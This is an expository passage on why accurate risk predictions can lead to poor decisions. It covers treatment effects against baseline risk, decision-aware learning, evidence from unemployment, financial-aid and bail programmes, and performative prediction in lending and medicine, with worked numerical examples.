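The effects of tutoring are harder to measure than baseline risk. A college can learn baseline risk from untutored students alone, but to learn the effects it needs comparable students with and without tutoring, ideally from a randomised trial, and it needs more of them. Suppose a trial has 100 tutored and 100 untutored students from each of two groups. The gap in baseline risk between the groups is 30 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 7. The gap between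 the two treatment effects is 15 points, with a standard error of about 9. The college would almost certainly identify the group at higher risk, but more often than not it would find no statistically significant difference between the effects.

### An action that works for everyone

The two rules coincide if the help always works, because everyone who would have failed then passes, and the treatment effect equals the baseline risk. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in a simple model, this is also the only case in which a perfect forecast is the most useful thing to know.

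In this model, hidden circumstances determine each person's outcome. A planner can measure something about the person and then take an action that changes one of the circumstances, at a cost. A measurement has *prediction value* if it helps forecast the outcome, and *action value* if it leads to outcomes that improve by more than the actions cost.

Here is a version of their example with round numbers. A college has 1,600 first-year students, and a student comes back for a second year only if she has enough money and understands the calculus she needs. 900 students have both, 300 lack only money, 300 lack only calculus and 100 lack both. The college can give each student either financial aid or tutoring, but not both. Aid fixes the lack of money, tutoring fixes the lack of calculus, and each costs half of what keeping a student is worth. The college can find out one yes-or-no fact about each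 student.

| What the college finds out | Wrong forecasts of who leaves | Best response | Students kept | Net gain, in students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she will leave | 0 | Help nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Whether she lacks money | 300 | Aid for those 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Whether she lacks calculus but has enough money | 400 | Tutoring for those 300 | 300 | 150 |

The perfect forecast flags 700 students. Tutoring all of them would keep 300 of them enrolled but cost as much as keeping 350 is worth, so the college would be better off doing nothing. The facts that give less accurate forecasts lead to better decisions because they indicate what kind of help a student needs.

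Liu and colleagues call an action *sufficient* if it guarantees a good outcome for every person. They prove that a perfect forecast has the highest possible action value if and only if a sufficient action exists. If the planner's best action fails for some of the people whom the forecast flags, then a measurement that flags only the people the action would save produces the same number of good outcomes for less money. If the action never fails, no measurement can save money this way. The same action has to work for everyone, because a planner who knows only the forecast can't tell which action would help whom. Even in combination with other measurements, the forecast usually falls short of the highest value, because the planner could replace it with something more useful.

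The proof covers yes-or-no outcomes and a planner who already knows how the circumstances produce the outcome. The better measurement may also be hard to get, since the theorem allows any combination of hidden circumstances. But some real facts come close to such a measurement. A US student with a federal Pell grant has exceptional financial need and is in good academic standing, so money is likely to be what she lacks. In medicine, the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease points directly to a treatment, whereas a cough has many possible causes.

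Prediction may be enough even when the action is only nearly sufficient. In Los Angeles County, researchers have used records from several public services to predict who will become homeless, so that outreach workers can offer those people cash to spend on whatever is most urgent. In the *Bridging* paper, Liu and colleagues suggest that prediction alone is adequate here if the payments work well enough that differences between recipients hardly matter.

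### Training a model for its decisions

Even when a prediction is enough to decide, the model with the lowest average error may not give the best decisions. Suppose a driver has two routes, which will take 30 and 34 minutes. One model predicts 20 and 40 minutes, and another predicts 33 and 32. The second model is far more accurate, with an average squared error of 6.5 against 68, but a driver who used it would choose the slower route. The first model would lead the driver to the faster route because it ranks the two correctly.

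*Decision-aware learning* trains a model on the quality of the decisions it leads to. For a model with adjustable numbers θ, let D*(xᵢ, θ) be the decision that would be best in case i if the model's forecast were correct. Training then looks for the θ that minimises

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(D*(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

This objective looks like empirical risk, but its loss scores a decision and an outcome instead of a prediction and an outcome. If the forecast probabilities were exactly right, predicting first and then choosing the best action would already be optimal. The new objective matters only because real models make mistakes, and it trains the model to avoid the ones that lead to worse decisions.

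Decision loss is harder to minimise than ordinary loss. A small change to a travel-time forecast usually leaves the chosen route the same, so the loss stays constant until the route changes, then jumps. Where it is constant, it doesn't show which way to adjust the model, so researchers use smoother substitutes. When there are only a few possible actions, a simpler option is to skip the forecast and learn a rule that maps features directly to actions.

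Decision-aware learning fixes the mismatch between the size of a prediction error and how bad the resulting decision is, but it doesn't solve the tutoring problem. The formula scores whatever decision the model recommends against a recorded yᵢ. That works for travel times because one driver's choice barely affects them. But if the model recommends tutoring a student whom the college did not tutor, the file has no record of how that student would have done with tutoring.

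### What happened in real programmes

In the 1990s, US states began to predict which claimants would stay on unemployment benefits longest and to require those people to take part in job-search help. Kleinberg and colleagues list forecasting unemployment as an umbrella problem, because a worker can use the forecast to decide how much to save. The states instead used forecasts to assign a service, assuming that the people expected to stay on benefits longest would gain the most from it.

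Kentucky's version allowed a test of this assumption. The state scored claimants from 1 to 20, and each local office worked down from the highest score until it ran out of places. When several claimants tied for the last places, a random draw decided between them. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) used these draws as an experiment, comparing 1,236 claimants who had to take part with 745 who didn't.

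The programme itself shortened time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks, raised earnings over the following year by about $1,050 and cut benefit payments by about $143 per person, against an administrative cost of about $12. Much of the effect came from the letter telling people they had to take part, before anybody had received any help. About 13% of the people who had to take part left the benefit rolls after the first two weeks, compared with 4% of the others.

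The ranking did less well. Black and colleagues found no sign that high scorers benefited more. Time on benefits fell by 2.2 weeks for people with scores of 6 to 13, 1.9 weeks for scores of 14 or 15, 3.1 weeks for a score of 16 and 1.9 weeks for scores of 17 to 19, but those differences could easily be chance. The effects on earnings differed significantly but showed no clear pattern across scores, ranging from a loss of about $1,260 at scores of 14 or 15 to a gain of about $4,180 at 16. The estimates for each band are imprecise because the draws covered only the marginal score in each office.

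They also compared the two groups by how long people stayed on benefits. The effect was concentrated in the middle of that range, with little change among people who would otherwise have used up nearly all their entitlement. The *Bridging* paper treats this as evidence that people at moderate predicted risk gained the most. But the comparison sorts people by their time on benefits rather than their risk scores, so an office can't use it to choose people in advance.

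Students in the US have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In a larger experiment in 2017, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, randomly chose half of 25,167 community-college students to receive extra reminders by text and email. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the results to compare rules for choosing whom to remind. They estimated what would have happened if the university had used each rule to pick half of the students.

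Reminding only the students least likely to apply without a reminder would have produced less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding a random half would have produced half the gain, and reminding the students with the largest estimated effects would have produced 68% of it. Athey and colleagues estimated these effects with a causal forest, a method that repeatedly splits people into groups whose responses to treatment differ and compares treated and untreated people within each group. They ranked each student without using that student's own outcome, because using it would have made the method look better than it was.

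The students least likely to apply seem to have been hard to persuade with a text message. Many of the students who didn't respond had left college. The reminders worked better on students who were already close to applying. Choosing the students most likely to apply did well, and it beat the causal forest when the number of reminders was large. Before the experiment, it could have seemed reasonable to target either the least likely or the most likely applicants.

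The best rule combined the two kinds of information and produced about 75% of the gain. It started with an ordinary forecast of who would apply without a reminder, then assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor is 1.35, a student's chance rises from 10% to 13%, from 50% to 57%, or from 90% to 92%, so students in the middle gain the most. Estimating one factor takes much less data than estimating a separate effect for every kind of student. The forecast was useful, but the researchers needed an experiment to learn how to use it. Athey and colleagues also cite a marketing study by Ascarza (2018), in which a campaign to keep customers did considerably worse when it targeted those most likely to leave than when it targeted those with the largest estimated effects.

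In criminal courts, the same forecast can be enough to choose one action but not another. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so jail is close to sufficient for preventing that outcome, and the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues could rely largely on predicted risk. Supervised release, which lets a defendant go home under conditions, is a weaker measure. In Cook County, Illinois, where the condition is electronic monitoring, the county for a time recommended supervised release for defendants whose predicted risk, if released without conditions, was above a threshold.

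In the *Bridging* paper, Liu and colleagues estimate the effect of this supervision on missed court dates. It was somewhat more effective for riskier defendants, which supports the county's rule. But at similar levels of risk, the effect was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic ones. A single risk threshold would therefore put some people on monitors for little benefit and leave out others for whom monitoring would do more. The estimates come from ordinary court records, not a trial, so they are reliable only if there is no unmeasured confounding, and Liu and colleagues warn against drawing firm policy conclusions from them. Judges were also free to ignore the recommendations.

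Some predictions are not tied to any clear action. Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout-risk score for every student in grades 6 to 9 from 2012 to 2023. It fitted the model by empirical risk minimisation on more than 40 features, but it never told schools what to do for a student with a high score, and it did not systematically record what they did. An observational study by Perdomo and colleagues (2023), which the *Bridging* paper summarises, suggested that the scores had little or no effect on students. It also found that information about schools and districts could direct help as well as individual scores could. In a separate study of machine learning in education, which *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* cites, one education researcher said that predicting things better does not improve them.

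Georgia State University paired its data with a specific form of help, a data-driven advising programme that raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The contrast with Wisconsin supports only limited conclusions, because Georgia State's students were older and the trial tested the whole programme, so it didn't measure how much the predictions contributed. It does show that students can gain from a programme that combines predictions with advisers who act on them.

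### Putting the neediest first

So far, we have called a rule better if it prevents more bad outcomes. But a hospital might give a liver to the patient who would die soonest without it, even if a transplant would add more years to someone else's life, and many people would find that defensible. This raises the question of whether need can justify targeting by baseline risk when doing so lowers the total benefit.

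The *Bridging* paper gives several reasons why an agency might give priority to the people at highest risk, even if helping others would have a larger effect. Doing so fits common ideas about who deserves help and is easier to defend in public. A long spell out of work may itself be a sign that someone is badly off, so an agency could reasonably want to help those people first. Help may also do little for the most disadvantaged people because other barriers, such as night shifts, get in their way, so a rule that always selects for the largest effect could keep passing over the people whom existing services already fail.

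However, in the tutoring example, 15 more students fail under the need rule than under the treatment-effect rule. The need rule does narrow the gap in failure rates between the groups from 30 points to 25, whereas the treatment-effect rule widens it to 50. But to prefer the need rule for that reason, the college would have to value preventing one failure in group A more than preventing four in group B. That is a large difference in weight, though a much smaller one would be enough in cases where tutoring's effects on the two groups are closer. It is also doubtful that group A's need gives its members a claim to tutoring in particular, since tutoring barely helps them. It might be better to pay for something that does help, such as financial aid that lets them drop a shift at work.

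Need is also a poor argument for imposing a burden such as an ankle monitor. A person's high risk can be a reason to offer them housing or counselling, but it doesn't make a monitor good for them. In the Cook County case, Liu and colleagues say that officials who think riskier people warrant more scrutiny should defend this on moral grounds rather than presenting it as efficient.

A rule that allocates help by need also has to measure need accurately. Many US cities have ranked homeless people for housing using the VI-SPDAT, an interview about vulnerability. Evaluations found that it could miss how vulnerable some people were and that some groups had worse outcomes, and its developer announced that cities should phase it out.

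How much the two aims conflict depends on the programme. If the people at highest risk also gain the most, a deployer doesn't have to choose between the aims. In the New York experiment, the students least likely to apply gained little, so the aims conflicted strongly. A deployer can't know how much they conflict until it estimates the effects, so it has reason to measure them even if it intends to put need first.

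### Starting from the decision

In the *Bridging* paper, Liu and colleagues propose settling these questions before anyone trains a model. The institution would first discuss with the people involved what it is trying to improve. It would then write down the available actions and how a prediction would lead to one of them, and only then choose between plain prediction, decision-aware learning and a rule based on treatment effects. It would compare the system with what staff would do without it, which is often to use a simple list of priority categories. Once the system is running, the institution would measure its effect on people's outcomes, with a randomised experiment where possible, instead of relying on a test-set score.

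This requires much more work from an institution than training a risk model does, and it may not be worth the effort. Treatment effects in social programmes are often close to zero and hard to tell apart. Staff may also disregard the recommendations. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the job programme with the largest estimated effect for each unemployed person, and the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

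Better targeting can also distract from the size of the budget. The paper cites theoretical work by Perdomo (2023), who found that when resources are very scarce, adding more usually does more good than allocating existing ones better. In the tutoring example, switching from the worst rule to the best raises the number of failures prevented from 5 to 20. Paying for another 100 places prevents 25, and the college doesn't need a model to decide who gets them.

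## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy using economic theory and statistics alone. If a respected institute publishes a forecast, businesses and investors act on it, and their actions change the economy being forecast. Astronomers don't have this problem, because publishing a prediction of an eclipse doesn't affect when it happens. Morgenstern thought the difficulty affected predictions about society in general. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its survey of the subject with him.

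A college has the same difficulty when it tutors the students it expects to fail. A forecast is *performative* if making it or acting on it changes the outcome it is about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A high predicted risk of death can be self-fulfilling, because it can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A high predicted risk of readmission can be self-negating, because it can lead staff to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital.

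### Public forecasts that come true

In 1954, two papers partly answered Morgenstern. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where voters may rally to the expected winner or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked whether a public forecast could change events and still come true.

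Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows if the forecaster publishes ŷ. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). At least one such forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a square plot with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

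Take the lender again, and suppose it publishes a single default forecast, t, for a group of similar applicants and sets their interest rate accordingly. A higher rate means higher instalments, which cause more people to default. Say the default rate turns out to be

0.2 + 0.6t

A forecast of 0% leads to 20% of the group defaulting, and a forecast of 100% leads to 80%. If the lender forecasts 20%, then 32% default. The only forecast that comes true is 50%, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

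The three economists proved that a correct public forecast exists, but they didn't provide an efficient way to find one. They also left open whether it is a good forecast to make.

### Retraining until the model stops changing

Machine learning researchers ignored the problem for decades because their standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption and kept the rest of the theory. Their main tool is the *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and labels that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For the lender, θ is the forecast t. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

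A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E(loss(θ; Z)), where the cases Z come from D(θ)

There are then two ways for a model to be the best:

- It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk on D(θ), the data that this model produces.
- It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data it produces itself.

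A deployer can check for stability by retraining on the data it already has and seeing whether it gets the same model back. Checking for optimality is much harder, because data collected under one model generally don't show how well another would perform once deployed.

Institutions retrain their models when the data change. In the framework, each round of retraining picks the model with the lowest risk on the data that the previous model produced. Suppose the lender starts with records from a time when everyone paid the lowest interest rate and 20% defaulted. With squared loss, the best single forecast for any set of records is their average default rate, so each forecast in the table below equals the default rate in the row above it.

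| Round | Forecast | Default rate that follows | Squared error on those loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 32.0% | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 39.2% | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 43.5% | 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 46.1% | 0.249 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.250 |

Perdomo and colleagues found a condition under which retraining always settles down like this. It involves three numbers:

- ε, the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. For the lender, ε is 0.6, because a change of 10 points in the forecast moves the default rate by 6 points. (With richer data, the distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work it takes to turn one into the other, counting the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.)
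- β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Mathematicians call a loss with γ above zero strongly convex.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Suppose the lender changes its model by d. The data then shift by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss changes by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. Retraining moves the model to that lowest point, so each change is at most βε/γ times the one before, and this factor is below 1. For squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The lender's distance from the stable forecast shrinks to 0.6 of its previous value with each retraining, from 0.30 to 0.18 to 0.108.

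Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the chance of a jam on one road, and every driver avoids the road if the forecast is 50% or more and takes it otherwise. A forecast of 100% leads to an empty road, so the next model forecasts 0%, which leads to a jam, and the forecasts keep alternating because no stable forecast exists. Jumps like this are realistic because many institutions act on thresholds, such as schools that give extra attention to students below a certain score. Retraining can also swing between extremes if the loss isn't strongly convex, even when the model's effect on the data is very weak.

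### Learning and steering

The last column of the lender's table shows the error getting worse each time. With a default rate of 0.2 + 0.6t, the expected squared error works out as

PR(t) = 0.2 + 0.2t − 0.2t²

The error is highest at t = 0.5. Retraining has led the lender to the only perfectly calibrated forecast, which is also the least accurate one it could have made. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an error of 0.20.

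Each retraining would have looked like an improvement to the lender at the time. After the first round, 32% of borrowers had defaulted, and changing the forecast from 0.20 to 0.32 would have reduced the error on their records from 0.232 to 0.218. But the new forecast led to higher interest rates, 39.2% of the next borrowers defaulted, and the error on their records was 0.244.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects with an identity. If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement, then

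PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's risk on current data, and lowering it is ordinary *learning*. The part in brackets is how much that risk changes because deploying the model changes the data, and lowering it is *steering*. Suppose the lender currently forecasts 0.5 and considers forecasting 0. Half of its current borrowers default, so the new forecast has a risk of 0.50 on current data, twice that of the old one. Deploying it would cut the default rate to 20%, which makes the steering term −0.30 and the total 0.20. Nothing in the lender's records shows that this would happen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it produces never give a reason to change it.

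Steering can also go the other way. A forecast of 1 scores 0.50 on current data and 0.20 after deployment, exactly like a forecast of 0, but it leads to 80% of borrowers defaulting instead of 20%. Squared error ranks the two equally because it falls when outcomes become more uniform, whether nearly everyone repays or nearly everyone defaults. (Whether training would actually lead a model to steer people is a question for a later section.)

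How much this matters depends on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. If the default rate were 0.2 + 0.1t, retraining would settle at a forecast of 22.2%, while the forecast with the lowest error would be 18.75%. Their errors would be 0.173 and 0.172, so the lender could ignore the difference. Perdomo and colleagues prove in general that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss changes when the outcome changes. In this example, the maximum distance is 0.1. For the original lender it is 0.6, which allows a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual distance is 0.5.

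The direction of the effect also matters. Suppose high forecasts led the lender to offer help instead of charging more, so that the default rate was 0.8 − 0.6t. Retraining would again settle at 0.5, but this time no other forecast would have a lower error.

Even a weak self-fulfilling effect can make exaggeration reduce a model's error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their example also works with two groups of borrowers. Suppose that if the model forecasts a 50% default rate for both groups, 70% of one and 30% of the other default, and that raising or lowering a group's forecast by 10 points moves its default rate one point in the same direction. The stable forecasts, which match the default rates they produce, are 72.2% and 27.8%. The forecasts with the lowest error are 75% and 25%, which lead to default rates of 72.5% and 27.5%. The performatively optimal model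 overstates the difference between the groups because doing so makes both slightly easier to predict.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supplies the method the economists of 1954 lacked. He proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently if the outcome stays within known bounds and the forecasts affect only outcomes, not people's features. This holds even if the outcome jumps when a forecast crosses a threshold.

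These forecasts satisfy a demanding form of calibration called *multicalibration*. Errors have to average out within many groups as well as overall. Formally, the forecaster chooses a list of functions c(x, p) of a person's features x and forecast p, and for each one,

E(c(x, p) · (y − p))

must be close to zero. If c is 1 for everybody, this is the economists' condition that the average forecast equals the average outcome. If c is 1 for women and 0 for men, errors must average out among women.

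The method forecasts one case at a time. For each new person, it checks the past errors on similar people who had similar forecasts. If forecasts near some value have tended to be too low, it tries a higher value, and if they have tended to be too high, it tries a lower one, until it finds a value at which the past errors balance. After n cases it has used n forecasting rules, and from then on it picks one of them at random for each person. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The rate is the same in ordinary supervised learning, where forecasts don't affect the outcomes.

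An example from the same paper shows why the random choice is necessary. In it, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if it is more. No single forecast is correct, because the event's probability always differs from it by 0.01. But a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average.

That forecaster is also useless. Its squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast could have here, while always forecasting 0 or always 1 would give an error of 0.01. Its forecasts are calibrated, but they make an event that could have been 99% predictable as uncertain as a coin toss.

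Perdomo connects this to the earlier theory by proving that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a forecaster that is multicalibrated against a set of models is also performatively stable with respect to them. Calibration algorithms therefore lead to stability. Morgenstern was wrong to think that a public forecast can't be valid, but a valid, stable forecast may still be far from optimal.

A low error is no guarantee of a good outcome either, as the lender's forecast of 1 shows.

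### When better accuracy means worse care

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines when a medical prediction model could harm patients and still do well on the usual tests. Its main example is a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less, so the centre decides to keep it for the patients with the best chance of living another six months. The centre uses its old records to train a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy.

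Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy. Here is what could happen to 200 patients, with made-up survival figures:

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

AUC, the standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The centre has taken the treatment away from the patients who benefited from it and kept giving it to those who didn't. Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises by 0.10 because the patients who were already expected to do worse now do even worse.

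Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* if its use makes outcomes worse for some group of patients, and *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. The second definition is loose, since a model that nobody acts on would also count as self-fulfilling. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and that they now treat only the group with the higher score. If the treatment never hurts any group and doctors reserve it for patients with good prospects, the model is always self-fulfilling, however accurate it was on the old data.

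Under these assumptions, the change in AUC shows whether a model did harm, but only to someone who also knows what the score predicts and what doctors did before:

| What a high score predicts | Old practice | New practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat everyone | Treat those with good prospects | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome | Treat no one | Treat those with good prospects | Beneficial | Harmful |
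| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome | Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

Only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUC rises if this widens the gap between the groups' outcomes and falls if it narrows the gap. Suppose a hospital starts giving a drug to people whom a model rates as at high risk of a heart attack, and their rate of heart attacks drops from 40% to 20%, while the rate in an equally large low-risk group stays at 10%. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the drug is working. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model and so end the benefit to patients.

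Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of effects for the feature, the treatment and their combination to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models require unusual conditions. They kept only cases in which the treatment worked on average, as an approved treatment should. Harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Because the study used no patient data, it shows that such models are possible under ordinary conditions but not how many hospitals have one. Some doctors do use forecasts to decide whom to treat. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with poor prospects from treatment that is expected to be futile.

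Calibration gives a better warning than AUC. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survived after deployment, so a calibration check would reveal that something had changed. The usual remedy is to retrain, but the new model would predict 20%, be perfectly calibrated and keep the higher AUC. It would also be performatively stable, since doctors would keep withholding radiotherapy and survival would stay at 20%.

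Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it did not change outcomes. If the model predicts 40% survival for a group, for example, calibration means that 40% survived before deployment and 40% survive after it. Either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment doesn't affect survival in that group. So a hospital that hopes a model will improve care should expect the model's calibration to get worse. The proof relies on each group having its own score. With more features, a model could give the same score to different kinds of patients, and gains for some could cancel out losses for others.

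European and American drug regulators advise developers to monitor models after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that this advice focuses on predictive performance. Monitoring patients' outcomes would be more useful, although other policies and general trends can also change outcomes over time. The best test is a trial in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and their patients' outcomes are compared with those of other caregivers' patients.

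### Forecasts that prevent their own correction

Such errors can persist for years because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they no longer get ECMO, and their survival may get worse as a result. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them will be receiving it.

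A forecast can prevent people from learning whether it was right, even if it harms nobody. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Suppose a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway. The forecast was right and did the patient no harm, but the death isn't evidence of that, because withdrawing life support would have caused it even if the forecast had been wrong.

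*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) discusses one partial remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. As the paper notes, this leaves less data to learn from. The remedy also depends on some doctors having treated similar patients despite a poor forecast. This is the overlap condition from the section on labels, and it is less likely to hold when a model is widely adopted.

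### What the distribution map leaves out

Under the distribution map, deploying a given model always produces the same data, whichever models came before it. But if the lender charged high rates for five years and then cut them, many of its applicants would still have old defaults on their records. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension by Brown and colleagues in which the next distribution depends on both the model and the current distribution. A model is then long-term optimal if it has the lowest risk on the data that would eventually result from using it permanently.

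Retraining also takes longer than the theory suggests. Traffic adjusts to a new navigation model within hours, whereas a lender may wait years to learn who defaults. If each round in the lender's table took three years, the four rounds would take twelve, and other things would have changed in the meantime. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when the deployer must rely on real data and people respond slowly. A recession could also raise the default rate in the year the lender introduced a new model, and the lender couldn't tell from its own records how much of the increase the model had caused.

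The most serious gap is that nobody knows what real distribution maps look like. After half a decade of research, Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded one by deploying different models and collecting the resulting data. Such a study would be expensive and perhaps unethical, and it would cover only the models the researchers tried. Experiments therefore use invented data, or real data with an invented response. For the test in the founding paper, for example, Perdomo and colleagues combined a real credit dataset with a formula for how applicants would react. The theorems can be used to work out what follows if ε is 0.1 or 0.6, but there is little evidence about which is closer to the true value for any particular lender. This is a good reason not to treat the lender's disastrous 0.5 as typical.

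The basic version of the theory is also unrealistic in making D depend on the model's exact parameters, which the public rarely sees. Borrowers respond to the interest rate they get, and drivers respond to the route on their screen. Later versions let the data depend only on the model's predictions, which is more plausible and can make the mathematics easier.

### Putting the outcome in the loss

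Most of this research keeps accuracy as the goal, so it gives no basis for choosing between the lender's two best forecasts. The framework also allows other goals. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) consider school systems that predict who will graduate so that staff can help the students who might not. If y is 1 for a student who graduates and 0 otherwise, squared error measures how accurate the school's forecasts are, while the loss 1 − y doesn't include the forecast and is lower on average when more students graduate.

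For the lender, y = 1 is a default, so the corresponding loss is y itself. Its average is 0.2 + 0.6t, which is lowest at t = 0. The lender can also keep the squared error and add a penalty for defaults. With any such penalty, however small, t = 0 and t = 1 no longer tie, and t = 0 has the lowest average loss.

A forecast of 0 would be false, because 20% of borrowers would still default. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by modelling the chance of an outcome as a function of both a person's features and the decision about that person, which here is the interest rate. The lender can then truthfully forecast that 20% of these applicants will default at the lowest rate and 80% at the highest, and choose a rate using any loss it likes. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest much the same fix for the loan example. This approach again uses the idea of potential outcomes, with one forecast for each possible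 action.

Kim and Perdomo contribute a way to serve many goals with one predictor. Members of a school board might disagree about how to weigh graduation against cost, and training a new model for every proposal would be slow. Kim and Perdomo call a predictor a *performative omnipredictor* if, for every loss on a given list, choosing the decision with the lowest predicted loss does about as well as the best decision rule in a comparison set. The list can include losses with opposite aims, such as y and 1 − y.

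Fitting a standard model may not achieve this. Suppose there are two kinds of students and two kinds of help, and each kind of help suits a different kind of student. Of the students who get the help that suits them, 80% graduate, compared with 20% of those who get the other kind. If a school assigns help at random, half of each kind of student graduate, and so do half of the students who get each kind of help. A logistic regression with separate effects for the kind of student and the kind of help will predict 50% for everybody, so it can't help the school choose between them. Adding a term for the combination would solve this example, but a real school doesn't know in advance which terms it needs.

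Kim and Perdomo start with a rough predictor and repeatedly audit it. For each loss on the list, they compare the average loss that the predictor implies with the average loss in the data, both for the rules in the comparison set and for the rule that the predictor itself recommends. Where the two don't match, they correct the predictor. Once everything matches, the recommended rule can't do noticeably worse than any rule in the set:

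actual loss of recommended rule ≈ its predicted loss ≤ predicted loss of the other rule ≈ actual loss of the other rule

The middle inequality holds because the predictor recommends the decision with the lowest predicted loss. The predictor can be wrong about many details of how people respond, as long as these averages are right. The audit needs only ordinary supervised learning, even though the problem seemed to break supervised learning's assumptions.

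The method needs randomised data on each decision and each kind of person. A lender could randomly vary interest rates within a modest range, and a school could randomly assign two promising kinds of help, but a hospital couldn't randomly withhold a treatment that it knows works. The method also assumes that outcomes are yes-or-no, that the number of possible decisions is limited, and that a decision about one person doesn't affect anybody else. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that real schools have limited resources, so helping one student can mean less help for another. Nor does the method cover people who change their own features to get a better decision, which a later section discusses.

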